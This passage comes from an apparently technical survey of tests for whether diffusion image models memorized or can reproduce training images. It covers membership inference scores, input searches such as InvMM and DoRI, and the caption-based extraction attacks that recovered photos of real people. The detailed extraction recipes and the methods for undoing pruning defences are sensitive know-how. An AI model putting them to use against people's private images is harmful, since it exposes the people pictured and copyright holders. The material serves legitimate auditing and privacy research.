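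Duan and colleagues trained DDPM models on random halves of four datasets and used the other halves as non-members. On CIFAR-10, SecMI had an AUC of 0.881 and found 9.1% of members at an FPR of 1%. In a second version, a small neural network takes the error at every pixel as input instead of the total error. This raised the AUC to 0.951 and the share of members found to 38%, but they trained that network on a fifth of the actual members, which an outside auditor would not have.

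SecMI also got an AUC of 0.707 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 without further training. The members came from LAION, the web-scraped collection behind Stable Diffusion, and the non-members came from COCO, so the score may partly reflect differences between the two collections. When Lian, Cai and Li (2025) used members and non-members with matching distributions in *Unveiling Impact of Frequency Components on Membership Inference Attacks for Diffusion Models*, SecMI's AUC fell to 0.510.

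### PIA: one prediction as the noise

Every point on a DDIM path without randomness mixes the clean image with the same noise, so a single noise array determines the whole path. Kong, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization*, get that array from one prediction. Their test, PIA, runs the network on the clean image at timestep 0 and treats the output as the noise. It then mixes the image with this noise at a higher timestep and measures how far the network's new prediction is from the first one:

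score = ‖f(x_0, 0) − f(√a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · f(x_0, 0), t)‖

PIA needs only two passes. Kong and colleagues chose timestep 0 because it is closest to the original image, where they expected the network to fit best. Rao and colleagues later found that predictions below timestep 10 are unreliable, which weakens that argument. The first prediction may not resemble Gaussian noise, so a variant called PIAN rescales it to have the same average absolute value as Gaussian noise, about 0.8.

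The table gives the scores that Kong and colleagues reported in 2023, with the AUC before the slash and the TPR at 1% FPR after it.

| Test | Passes | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 1 | 0.847 / 6.9% | 0.849 / 10.0% |
| SecMI | 12 | 0.881 / 9.1% | 0.894 / 12.7% |
| PIA | 2 | 0.885 / 13.7% | 0.896 / 17.1% |
| PIAN | 2 | 0.878 / 31.2% | 0.882 / 32.8% |

PIAN's AUC is slightly below PIA's, but it finds about twice as many members at a low false-positive rate, so it is the better test for accusing a developer. All these models were small and heavily trained. DDPM's default CIFAR-10 settings use 800,000 steps of 128 images each, or about 4,100 passes over 25,000 images.

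### Regenerating from inverted noise

SecMI and PIA need gray-box access. The test in *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs only the finished image, but the tester must be able to choose the starting noise. It works because Stable Diffusion's noise schedule doesn't erase the image completely. At the last timestep, the image still has a weight of 0.068 in the mixture of image and noise. This gives a signal-to-noise ratio, a_T / (1 − a_T), of 0.00468, compared with 0.00004 in the original DDPM schedule. During training, the model can therefore learn to connect this faint trace with the full image.

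Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO photographs, then generated two pictures from each photograph's caption, one starting from random noise and the other from the noise that DDIM inversion produced for the photograph. For photographs in the fine-tuning set (members), inverted noise reduced the average distance between the generated picture and the original from 0.403 to 0.247. For non-members, it increased the distance from 0.496 to 0.539. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 0.093 to 0.293. Inverted noise also moved the two groups in opposite directions in models fine-tuned on Pokémon drawings and Flickr photographs. Non-members may end up further away because sampling used stronger guidance than inversion and so departed from the path that inversion had followed.

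For those measurements, they inverted the photographs with the fine-tuned model itself, which an outsider to a closed service cannot do. The actual test uses the public base model instead:

1. Invert the candidate with the base model and the candidate's caption, using 100 steps and weak guidance.
2. Give the resulting noise and the same caption to the fine-tuned model and generate a picture in 50 steps.
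3. Measure the pixel distance between the picture and the candidate, and label the candidate a member if the distance is below a threshold.

The base model had not trained on the fine-tuning set, so inverting images with it should affect members and non-members alike. Any difference between their regenerated images should come from the fine-tuning. With guidance, each step needs one prediction with the prompt and one without, so one candidate takes about 300 passes. Testing 2,000 images took roughly eight hours, or 14 seconds each.

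The table shows the results, again as AUC and TPR at 1% FPR. The number of passes is the number of training steps divided by the number of members, since each step used one image.

| Fine-tuning set | Members | Passes | Inverted noise | Random noise | Inverted noise, machine-written caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 416 | 36 | 0.824 / 14.0% | 0.557 / 6.5% | – |
| Text-to-image-2M | 500 | 60 | 0.892 / 21.6% | 0.728 / 10.5% | 0.715 / 6.8% |
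| Flickr | 1,000 | 60 | 0.762 / 16.0% | 0.573 / 5.0% | 0.578 / 4.8% |
| COCO | 2,500 | 60 | 0.905 / 21.8% | 0.622 / 7.0% | 0.635 / 5.6% |

The best result, on COCO, is good for a test that uses only finished images. But the model trained on each COCO photograph 60 times, while Duan and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made less than one pass over the LAION subset they sampled. Such tests weaken quickly with less fine-tuning. When Lian and colleagues halved the number of training steps on COCO in their 2025 paper, SecMI's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.720 and its TPR from 16.8% to 3.6%. So the results in the table are relevant to someone who suspects that a small studio fine-tuned a public model on a few hundred of their drawings, but they provide little evidence about whether a photograph was in the base model's training data.

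The caption matters almost as much as the noise. When Lian and colleagues replaced the training captions with captions from the BLIP captioning model, the COCO result dropped almost to the level of random noise. An artist who doesn't know the training caption should test several plausible ones on both the candidate and a set of non-members. If changing the caption shifts the candidate's distance by as much as the non-members differ from one another, the test is inconclusive.

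Choosing the wrong base model does less harm if it is related to the right one. Inverting the candidates with Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave an AUC of 0.880, but inverting them with SDXL-turbo, whose architecture is quite different, gave an AUC of 0.769 and a TPR of 8.4%.

Lian and colleagues set the threshold so that 15% of non-members fall below it, and on COCO this classified 82.5% of images correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this means finding about 80% of the members while wrongly flagging 15% of the non-members. This might be good enough to choose images for closer inspection, but not to accuse anyone of training on them.

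The regeneration test was more robust than SecMI to a training method that tries to prevent memorization by skipping images the model appears to have memorized. This defence reduced SecMI's AUC on COCO to 0.512, but reduced the regeneration test's AUC only to 0.867. An auditor who finds nothing in the intermediate predictions therefore still has a reason to try regeneration.

### Fine detail and plain images

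Like the denoising error, these tests tend to give plain pictures better scores than detailed ones, whether or not the model trained on them. Pixel distance adds up the squared difference at every pixel, and no model exactly restores details such as grass, hair and printed text, even in its own training images, so these details account for most of the distance. The three remedies below are meant to remove the part of the score that depends on how hard the picture is to reconstruct.

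The Fourier transform splits an image into waves, from broad shading to fine texture. Lian and colleagues (2025) used it to measure the share of each image that is fine detail, and found that the scores of the loss threshold, SecMI and PIA all rise with this share. On COCO, the share averaged 0.604 for members that the loss threshold missed and 0.424 for non-members that it wrongly flagged.

Each of these tests compares a predicted image with a target image. The filter transforms both into frequency components, multiplies the high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, by 0.2, transforms the images back and then measures the distance between them. On the COCO fine-tune, it raised the loss threshold's AUC from 0.879 to 0.983 and its TPR at 1% FPR from 4.8% to 42%. It raised SecMI's TPR from 16.8% to 27.4%. Filtering cannot create a difference between training images and other images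 where none is measurable, and on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 it raised SecMI's AUC only from 0.510 to 0.519.

An auditor can detect this problem by plotting the scores of known non-members against their share of fine detail. If the scores rise with detail, a low score for a plain candidate is weak evidence. The auditor can also score the candidate with and without the filter. If the verdict changes, it probably depends on texture.

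Medical images combine both extremes, since a brain scan has sharp tissue edges against a large black background. Zhao and colleagues trained diffusion models on brain MRI scans and on chest X-rays, and thresholding the loss gave AUCs of 0.428 and 0.390, worse than guessing. Their method splits each image into 8-by-8-pixel patches and scores how sharply each patch varies. It drops the plainest 15% and the most detailed 15%, then compares the rest before and after a SecMI-style round trip. On the X-rays, the AUC rose from SecMI's 0.907 to 0.971 and the TPR from 17.6% to 40.9%. Removing only the detailed patches gave an AUC of 0.968, so most of the gain on X-rays came from ignoring fine detail.

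The AUC on MRI scans rose from 0.708 to 0.926, but this result is harder to interpret because the members came from 16 institutions and the non-members from a different one. Differences between scanners could therefore produce part of the gap. The X-rays don't have this problem because Zhao and colleagues split them at random. On CIFAR-10, the method did worse than PIA, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.878.

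**Comparing structure instead of pixels.** Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Structural Memorization*, argue that a model trained on billions of pictures cannot remember every pixel but may remember the layout. Their test inverts the image only to timestep 100, using two passes, decodes the noisy latent into a picture and compares it with the original without regenerating anything. They measure the similarity with SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the average brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance σ_xy of two patches x and y:

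SSIM = (2μ_x μ_y + C_1)(2σ_xy + C_2) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C_1)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C_2))

C_1 and C_2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. A value near 1 means the structure survived, which counts as evidence that the image was in the training data.

The test had an AUC of 0.920 and a TPR of 51.2% at 1% FPR on Stable Diffusion 1.1 without fine-tuning. Changing the guidance scale from 0 to 5 made almost no difference on a related model, because the caption has little influence at such low noise. The test was also more robust than SecMI when Li and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the pixels, with an AUC of 0.710 compared with 0.566.

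The scores are high for a model that trained on billions of images, but the members came from LAION and the non-members from COCO, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the collections. SSIM also makes plain pictures look more damaged than textured ones by the same noise, the reverse of the bias in pixel distance. If random noise with a variance of 0.01 is added to a textured patch with a variance of 0.04, the second factor of the SSIM, ignoring the constants, is 0.08 / 0.09, or 0.89. For a plain patch with a variance of 0.001, it is 0.002 / 0.012, or 0.17. If one collection has more plain pictures than the other, SSIM could therefore separate them without any memorization. An auditor can check this by running the test with a model that trained on neither collection, since any gap that remains comes from the pictures.

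Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, measured a CIFAR-10 model's denoising errors at the noise level that best separates members from non-members, and the two groups still overlapped by 45%. To correct for how difficult each image is to denoise, they compare its errors at nearby noise levels. They assume that difficulty multiplies these errors by roughly the same factor, so subtracting one log-error from another cancels the factor.

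Their first method, temporal self-calibration, takes the log-error ℓ at a middle noise level and subtracts the average of the log-errors at a lower and a higher level:

score = ℓ(middle) − ½ · (ℓ(lower) + ℓ(higher))

On the original DDPM schedule, these levels are at roughly timesteps 190, 60 and 430. Suppose a plain non-member image has errors of 0.020, 0.010 and 0.005 at the lower, middle and higher levels. Its middle error equals the geometric mean of the other two, so its score is 0. Now suppose a detailed member image has errors of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.05. Its middle error is eight times as large, so a simple threshold on that error would wrongly pick the non-member as the member. But the geometric mean of its outer errors is 0.10, so its score is log(0.8), or −0.22, which correctly suggests membership.

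With 15 passes per image, the method found 62.3% of the training images in CIFAR-10 at a 1% false positive rate, while PIAN found 30.9%. It also did better than the older tests on Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10-U, but found only 12.3% of training images on the first and 9.6% on the second. An auditor can plot a candidate image's error at each noise level alongside the errors of similar images that were not in the training set. Low error at every level suggests that the image is easy for the model, while a dip only at the middle levels suggests that it was in the training set.

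A much stronger method is available for fine-tuned models if the auditor can run both the fine-tuned model and its base model. Joseph and Hoshen subtract the base model's log-error from the fine-tuned model's. On COCO photographs the two log-errors had a correlation of 0.989, so the base model's error measures how difficult each image is almost perfectly, and the difference is mostly the effect of fine-tuning. With one noise draw, two passes and no caption, this method found 96.6% of the COCO members at 1% FPR. CLiD, a test that compares the errors with and without the true caption, found 44% with 15 passes.

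The comparison detects only images that the developer added during fine-tuning. An image that was in the base model's training data and was not used again would have a similar error in both models, so it would look like a non-member.

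## Searching for an input that reproduces a given image

A picture's owner who objects to a model reproducing it needs to know whether any input makes the model generate it. Trying the likely caption many times is a reasonable start, but if that fails, another prompt or starting noise might still work. An input search keeps the network's weights fixed and optimizes the input, using the gradient of the denoising error on the target picture.

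A search may find an input that reproduces the image even if the network retained nothing of it. This is because the input has enough room to describe the image outright. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, the starting noise has as many, and the text embedding has 59,136. InvMM, the test by Ma and colleagues, handles this by measuring how unusual the input has to be. A newer test, DoRI, limits the number of optimization steps.

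### InvMM: a cloud of starting noises

InvMM looks for a whole cloud of starting noises that all regenerate the picture. The cloud is a Gaussian with its own mean μ_i and variance σ_i² for each coordinate i of the noise. Ordinary starting noise has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere, and the score is the KL divergence of the cloud from it:

score = ½ · Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1)

A low score indicates strong memorization. If the model produced the picture from every starting noise, the cloud could be ordinary noise and the score would be 0. A coordinate with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1 adds 0.005 to the score, while one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82. The score would be about 82 if all 16,384 coordinates were like the first, and about 13,400 if they were all like the second.

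If every noise in the cloud reproduces the picture, a fresh draw of ordinary noise reproduces it with probability at least e^−score. A score of 3 therefore means at least a 5% chance per generated image. A score of 82 puts that minimum close to zero, but copies could still be common, because a single Gaussian can miss most of the noises that work. Ma and colleagues saw many signs that the true set of such noises has a more complicated shape than a Gaussian.

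A cloud counts as working if the pictures generated from it have SSCD vectors within a distance of 1.0 of the target's, which equals a similarity of 0.5 for vectors of length 1. Running the full sampler at every optimization step would be too slow, so the search minimizes the denoising error for noise drawn from the cloud. It measures this error between the network's prediction of the clean picture and the target, which multiplies the usual squared error by (1 − a_t) / a_t. This gives more weight to the noisy timesteps, where the layout forms. The search was much less stable with the usual error.

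The full loss adds the score, with a weight λ:

loss = denoising error + λ · score

The results depend heavily on λ. With λ fixed at 1, the search failed on 92.4% of the faces from CelebA-HQ and 99.7% of those from FFHQ, two collections of portrait photographs. It succeeded on all of them with λ at 0, but nothing then kept the cloud near ordinary noise, so the scores were too high and understated memorization.

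InvMM therefore adjusts λ for each picture during the search. λ starts at 1 and rises slightly as long as the denoising error keeps falling. When the error stalls between two checks, 10 or 50 steps apart, the algorithm halves λ. The search stops once the pictures generated from the cloud copy the target, because further steps would only push the cloud away from ordinary noise. If that has not happened after 2,000 steps, the score is infinite.

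For text-to-image models, the search also optimizes the prompt. Each of the 75 free positions gets a probability for each of the 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, and the text encoder receives the weighted mixture of their vectors. Nobody could type these mixtures as a prompt. When Ma and colleagues forced each position to a single token, the outputs were unrelated to the target image. They also tried PEZ and AutoPrompt, which search for real tokens, on four images that the model reproduces almost every time from their captions. Both methods failed on all four, so a failed search for a readable prompt is weak evidence that no prompt works.

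The score depends only on the noise, so it doesn't penalize a strange prompt, although the mixtures must stay within the range of real token vectors.

### How well InvMM finds copied images

Ma and colleagues generated a million images with a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10 and found near copies of 99 training images. They then tested how well InvMM and the plain denoising error separate those 99 from 1,000 other training images. InvMM had an AUC of 0.997 and found 89.9% of the copied images at a false positive rate of 1%, while the plain denoising error had an AUC of 0.981 and found 41.4%.

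The CIFAR-10 result needs some caution because SSCD works badly on such tiny pictures. Ma and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts by hand and corrected the scores. More than half of the CIFAR-10 images were also impossible to invert, even with λ at 0. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network, which has 34 million parameters. Their face models have 314 million, and the search found a cloud for every face. Since a large enough network gives almost any picture a finite score, the auditor has to compare the candidate's score with those of other pictures.

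The Stable Diffusion 1.4 test of InvMM used 50 random images from LAION and 76 images that the model copies when given their captions. Without captions, InvMM got an AUC of 0.994 and found 84.2% of the copied images at an FPR of 1%. With only 50 comparison images, that FPR allows no false positives, so 64 of the 76 copied images scored lower than every comparison image. With captions, InvMM and the plain denoising error both separated the two groups perfectly, so the search is worth the extra computation mainly when the caption is unknown.

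Ma and colleagues suggest that InvMM did worse without captions because some of the random images are more memorized than their captions reveal. In another experiment, they kept the starting noise ordinary, fitted only the prompt and counted copies by eye. They found no copies of the random images, which gives their explanation little support. An imperfect search seems more likely to be the cause.

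That experiment also included 50 images that appear many times in LAION but that the model does not reproduce from their captions. For three of them, the best fitted prompt gave 53, 87 and 100 copies, so a test using only the captions would have missed these three images.

InvMM's scores also changed as expected when Ma and colleagues varied the training. They trained models on 2,500 CelebA-HQ faces, duplicating 250 of them, and the scores of those 250 fell as the number of copies rose. In 10,000 random samples, none of the 250 faces appeared when the model was trained without duplicates, 65 appeared with five copies of each and 237 with ten. A model trained only on the 250 faces reproduced none of them after the default 943 passes, 120 after three times as many and 181 after four times as many.

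Dataset size made little difference to copying when every image got the same number of training passes. People often observe more copying from small datasets, but they also tend to train on them for more passes.

### Pictures the model can reproduce without training on them

Ma and colleagues also compared InvMM with SecMI, the membership test based on a DDIM round trip. They used a model trained on 6,000 FFHQ faces and tested it on 600 of those faces as members and 250 CelebA-HQ faces as non-members. Both tests improved with longer training and more duplication, but SecMI separated members from non-members better. Some non-members had lower InvMM scores than some members, and noise drawn from the noise distributions found for these non-members regenerated their images almost exactly.

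They explain that some pictures need a lower denoising error than others before a person sees a copy. A simple portrait may be reproduced nearly intact at an error that would leave a detailed one unrecognizable, so an image outside the training set can look like a copy while a training image with a lower error does not.

The members and non-members came from different collections, so part of the overlap could reflect differences in lighting, cropping or retouching. CelebA-HQ faces may also be easier to regenerate. But these differences don't undermine the main finding, since the model did reproduce faces it had not trained on.

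A low InvMM score therefore indicates that the model can reproduce a picture, but calling the picture memorized requires separate evidence that it was in the training set. A developer also cannot use a high score to show that a picture was not in the training set.

### DoRI: testing whether a defence removed the picture

Some developers try to stop a model from copying training images by pruning it, or setting a small share of its weights to zero. NeMo, from *Finding NeMo*, prunes neurons in the cross-attention layers, where the text embedding enters the network. Wanda, originally a method for shrinking language models, ranks weights by their size times the strength of the signal they receive and prunes the top 1% in another set of layers. After either kind of pruning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly stops copying when given the captions that used to trigger copies.

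In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning had removed the pictures from the network. Their method, DoRI, starts from the caption's text embedding. At each step it draws new noise and new timesteps, measures the pruned network's denoising error on the picture, and changes the embedding to reduce that error. Because the noise changes at every step, the final embedding has to reproduce the picture from almost any starting noise. They count a picture as recovered if at least one of ten generations has an SSCD similarity to it above 0.7.

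The table shows the share of images recovered after a given number of steps. The last column is a control, with results from the same search on training images that the unpruned model had not memorized.

| Steps | After NeMo | After Wanda | Images not memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
| 50 | 99% | 72% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
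| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

A single step undid most of NeMo's effect, so NeMo seems to have broken little more than the link from the caption to the picture. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, 50 steps recovered 100% of the pictures after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

The search can start far from the caption. For one memorized picture, Kowalczuk and colleagues started from 100 random embeddings, and all of them led to a copy within 50 steps. The resulting embeddings were farther apart than the random starting points. Across all the pictures, random starts recovered 99% of them after NeMo and 78% after Wanda. An auditor can therefore use DoRI without knowing the caption.

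Pruning harder either made image quality much worse or left almost all the pictures recoverable. When Wanda removed 10% of the weights in its layers, DoRI recovered only 1% of the pictures, but the model's FID rose from 16.9 to 37.3. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Five rounds of NeMo, each aimed at the embeddings that DoRI had just found, still left 99% of the pictures recoverable.

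Fine-tuning the whole network did work. Kowalczuk and colleagues searched for triggers while they trained the network to generate similar pictures from them instead of copies. After five passes, DoRI recovered 2% of the pictures, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. SISS, an earlier method for unlearning individual images, left 39% recoverable.

### Did the search write the picture into the embedding?

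With enough steps, the search can also reproduce images the model has not memorized. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran DoRI for 1,000 steps on 100 such photographs from COCO, and every one yielded an almost perfect copy that passed the 0.7 threshold. A trigger embedding is therefore evidence of memorization only if the search finds it quickly. The search usually needed a few dozen steps at most for memorized images, but about 500 to reproduce the COCO photographs reliably.

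The fine-tuned model provides a further check, because the same 50 steps on the same pictures almost always failed there. If 50 steps were enough to encode a picture in the embedding, they should have worked on that model too. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because the fine-tuning had trained the network to resist exactly this kind of embedding.

The control in the table is more convincing, but it has limits. Its images came from the training set, so it shows that DoRI separates memorized training images from other training images. An image that DoRI fails to recover could easily be in the training set. Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran the control only on the unpruned model, while the recoveries came from pruned ones. Pruning probably makes it harder to force out an arbitrary image, which would make the control conservative, but that is a guess until someone runs the control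 on pruned models.

The number of steps also depends on the image. DoRI needed only about 200 steps to reproduce images that the model itself had generated from ordinary prompts, because the model could already produce something close to them. A plain product shot or stock portrait may also take few steps, so an auditor who calibrates on unusual photographs could mistake it for a memorized image.

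### Setting the step budget

An auditor can use the number of search steps needed to reproduce a picture as a score, and calibrate it on similar pictures known to be absent from the training set. The step budget is the largest number of steps at which the search reproduces no more than an acceptable share of these controls, such as 1%. As with the timestep, the auditor must set the budget before testing the candidate, and run every search on the same model with the same settings. A budget of 50 steps applies to DoRI's learning rate of 0.1 and batch size of 8, and would change with other settings.

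The table suggests that 50 steps is already a generous limit for deciding that a model memorized a picture. At 25 steps, none of the controls had succeeded, and DoRI had recovered 94% of the pictures after NeMo and 49% after Wanda. The limit matters most when screening many pictures, because even a 2% false positive rate can produce more false alarms than there are memorized pictures.

Limiting the length of the embedding also helps distinguish memorized pictures from others. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured the embeddings of 400,000 real captions and found that nearly all had lengths close to 250, with a standard deviation of about 2. By optimizing tokens, they found that real inputs can reach lengths from about 220 to 280. Without a limit, reproducing an arbitrary picture uses a much longer embedding. With the length capped at 280, DoRI needed 2,000 steps to reproduce pictures that the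 model had not memorized. With a cap of 220, it needed 10,000 steps for those pictures but still reproduced memorized ones in 50, even after pruning.

They conclude correctly that a cap alone cannot prevent false copies, but it widens the gap in the number of steps between memorized and other pictures from a factor of about 10 to about 200. This makes audits much safer, with almost no drawback.

Templates, where the model copies only part of a picture, are harder to judge. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared the foregrounds separately and found that 50 steps recovered 35% of templates after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, against 7% of the controls. Recovering one template is therefore much weaker evidence than recovering one exact copy.

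### A test that optimizes nothing

Another way around the objection is to avoid optimizing an input. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, feed the picture to the denoiser at a fixed noise level without adding noise, then repeatedly feed the output back in. If the result stays close to the original picture, the model retains it at that noise level. The critical scale is the highest noise level at which this happens.

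For an ideal denoiser, each pass moves the picture toward the weighted average of nearby training images. A picture stays put if it has many copies or few neighbours. If it makes up a small share θ of the training data and all other images are at distance d, the critical noise scale, below which it stays put, is about d / √(2 · log(1/θ)). Doubling d doubles this scale, but in a set of 50,000 images, increasing the number of copies from 8 to 800 raises it only by a factor of about 1.45.

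López Amado and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by repeating 64 images between 2 and 800 times. The median critical scale was between 1.04 and 1.43 for groups of images with at least 8 copies, and it rose by a factor of 1.38 from 8 copies to 800, close to the increase the formula gives. The median was 0.142 for images that appeared once and 0.137 for images outside the training set, so the test could hardly tell these two groups apart. In a model trained on the same images without the repeats, the repeated ones scored between 0.12 and 0.27, which rules out that they scored high simply because they were easy pictures.

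The critical scale can also be high for pictures that the model almost never generates. The team planted a few unusual images, such as coloured handwritten digits, in a training set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 100,000 samples from the trained model. Only images planted about 8 times or more were copied in the samples. At a false positive rate of 5%, the critical scale flagged 88% of the planted digits that had never appeared among the samples. It flagged only 26% of planted CIFAR-10 photographs, which have many similar neighbours. Looking for copies among generated pictures can therefore miss rare images that the model has retained.

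On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a version of the critical scale that scores each part of the picture separately distinguished exact copies from ordinary training images with an AUC of 0.997, and templates with an AUC of 0.993. A simpler score, the gap between the prompted and unprompted noise predictions, got 0.999 for both. The critical scale is more useful for checking whether a picture belongs to a particular caption. In a test that paired templates with the captions of other memorized images, it distinguished right pairs from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.939, against 0.696 for the best version of the simpler score.

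It also identified some pictures that the model retains without a caption. The model accurately filled in a masked quarter of one of them without a prompt.

### Why captions trigger copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4

Stable Diffusion 1.4 always passes 77 token positions to the network. A short caption fills only some of them, and the tokenizer fills the rest by repeating the end-of-text token. CLIP's training optimized only that token's embedding to represent the whole sentence, so the padding gives the network dozens of nearly identical summaries of the caption.

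*Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* tested 458 captions that reliably trigger copies. Each experiment replaced some of a caption's embeddings with zeros and compared the new picture with the one from the full embedding. Removing the original end-of-text embedding barely changed the picture (SSCD similarity 0.95). Removing the embeddings of the caption's own words lowered the similarity to 0.42, but much of the picture remained. Removing the padding embeddings lowered it to 0.07, and the copy disappeared.

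This suggests a simple defence. Padding with an exclamation mark instead of the end-of-text token cut the similarity to 0.14, and removing the end-of-text embedding as well cut it to 0.08. Neither change noticeably affected quality on 1,500 ordinary prompts.

The paper also attributes the near absence of exact copies in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a new text encoder, to different padding. The model's developers had also removed duplicates from its training data, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Kowalczuk and colleagues still found captions that trigger copies in version 2.0, which has the same new encoder. Padding seems to explain much of the copying in version 1.4, but it can't be the only cause.

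Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, instead trace copying to individual attention heads, which are parallel units within a cross-attention layer. They look for the heads whose attention changes most when the prompt is present. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, suppressing the prompt's effect on three such heads in each of the first four layers cut the average similarity to the training image from 0.51 to 0.16. Doing the same in all twelve later layers cut it only to 0.22 and weakened the match between pictures and prompts more.

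This appears to contradict Kowalczuk and colleagues, who argue that memorization has no fixed location. They found that embeddings that trigger the same picture produce activations that differ about as much as those for unrelated pictures. Pruning methods also pick different weights for each embedding. But Lian and colleagues choose the heads separately for each prompt, and their main tests use captions already known to trigger copies. Both results make sense if a caption reaches the stored picture through a few heads while other embeddings reach it by other routes.

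Changing the padding or suppressing heads also leaves the weights intact, so anyone who can run an open model can restore the original padding or switch the heads back on. The old captions will then reproduce the memorized images again without any search. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own defence, GUARD, which steers each generation away from memorized pictures but may leave some memorized information in the weights. Such defences can protect a service that controls how its model runs, but an auditor who has the weights should test the model with the defence both on and off.

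## Extracting training images without a candidate image

The tests so far all start from a particular picture. Without one, an auditor has to generate pictures from the model and look for copies of training images among them. Generating pictures is easy, but finding the rare copies among millions of ordinary outputs is hard. Most methods look for prompts that keep giving the same picture from different starting noise. An ordinary prompt gives a different picture each time, so a repeated picture is probably a copy.

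### Generating many pictures and looking for repeats

Nasr and colleagues applied this idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2023, in five steps:

1. They used CLIP to turn each of the 160 million training images into a vector, counted images with very similar vectors as near-duplicates, and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption with different random noise, 175 million in all.
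3. They compared the 500 pictures for each caption with one another. For each pair, they cut both pictures into 16 tiles and took the largest pixel distance between matching tiles. Distances over the whole picture had made many outputs look alike only because they shared a grey background.
4. They flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were all near-identical to one another. Requiring a group of ten gave fewer false alarms than looking for matching pairs.
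5. They ranked the flagged pictures by how closely each group agreed and compared them with the training images.

The attack extracted 94 training images, counting an output as a copy if it was within a pixel distance of 0.15 of the original. Checking the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs by eye brought the total to 109. The 50 highest-ranked outputs were all copies. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted reuse.

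The 109 images came from 0.03% of the captions tried. The model probably memorized a much smaller share of the whole training set, because all the captions tried belonged to the most duplicated 0.2% of the training images, which it was most likely to copy.

The true rate could be higher, because the search could miss copies. If a caption gives a copy 1% of the time, 500 tries produce five copies on average, and the chance of reaching the required ten is about 3%. The search also tried only captions from the training data, and its strict pixel-distance test rejects copies that the model has cropped or recoloured.

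Nasr and colleagues ran the same search on Imagen, which has 2 billion parameters to Stable Diffusion's 890 million. They found copies for 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated captions, or 2.3%, and concluded that Imagen memorizes much more than Stable Diffusion. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because 1,000 captions are a more extreme selection than the 350,000 used for Stable Diffusion. A fairer comparison would use the 1,000 most duplicated captions for both models.

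CIFAR-10 models take no captions, so Nasr and colleagues generated about a million pictures and compared them all with the training set. They found copies of 1,280 distinct training images, about 2.5% of the set. The pictures came from 16 models, each trained on a different random half of the data, which probably raised the total. Two public CIFAR-10 diffusion models reproduced only 232 and 301 training images in a million pictures each.

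### Counting partial copies

A team led by Gowthami Somepalli had looked for copies of training images in Stable Diffusion's output in 2022, using a looser standard. They prompted the model with the captions of 9,000 random images from LAION-Aesthetics, one of the collections it trained on, according to TRAILS's *Image-generating AI Can Copy and Paste from Training Data, Raising IP Concerns*, published by a University of Maryland institute. They then searched for training images similar to the outputs with an automated tool.

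*Image Generators Copy Training Data*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that 1.88% of the pictures generated in these tests had a similarity above 0.5 to some training image. Somepalli's team saw obvious replication above that score. The 1.88% rate is about 60 times the rate that Nasr and colleagues found, even though Somepalli's team did not select captions for duplication.

Most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from what each team counted. Somepalli's team compared pictures in fragments, so a copied sofa or background in an otherwise new picture could raise the score. Nasr and colleagues required the whole picture to match, pixel by pixel. The higher figure is more relevant to an image owner complaining about one copied element, and the lower one to someone worried that a model will output a whole private photograph.

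### Cheaper searches

The search by Nasr and colleagues needed roughly 2.8 billion passes through the network, even with only 16 steps per picture. Webster reduced this more than a thousandfold by looking only at the first step of generation, where captions that trigger copies already produce a sharp picture.

Webster scored the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images with one pass each. The score measures how much the network changes the starting noise in a single step:

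score = ‖noise − one-step prediction‖²

A high score suggests that the model has memorized the caption's image. For each of the 30,000 highest-scoring captions, Webster generated four one-step images from different noise, ran an edge detector on each, and counted the places where the same edges kept appearing. Four versions of the same copy share many more edges than four blurry images do. Textures and plain backgrounds still caused false alarms, which Webster reduced by generating 500 full images for the best candidates and checking for repeats.

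The table shows how many copies Webster confirmed in each model. The last column counts outputs that copied a training image other than the one paired with the caption.

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies | Templates | Copies of another image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 15 | 0 |
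| Midjourney v4 | Unknown | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| OpenJourney | No | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Realistic Vision | No | 90 | 32 | 15 |

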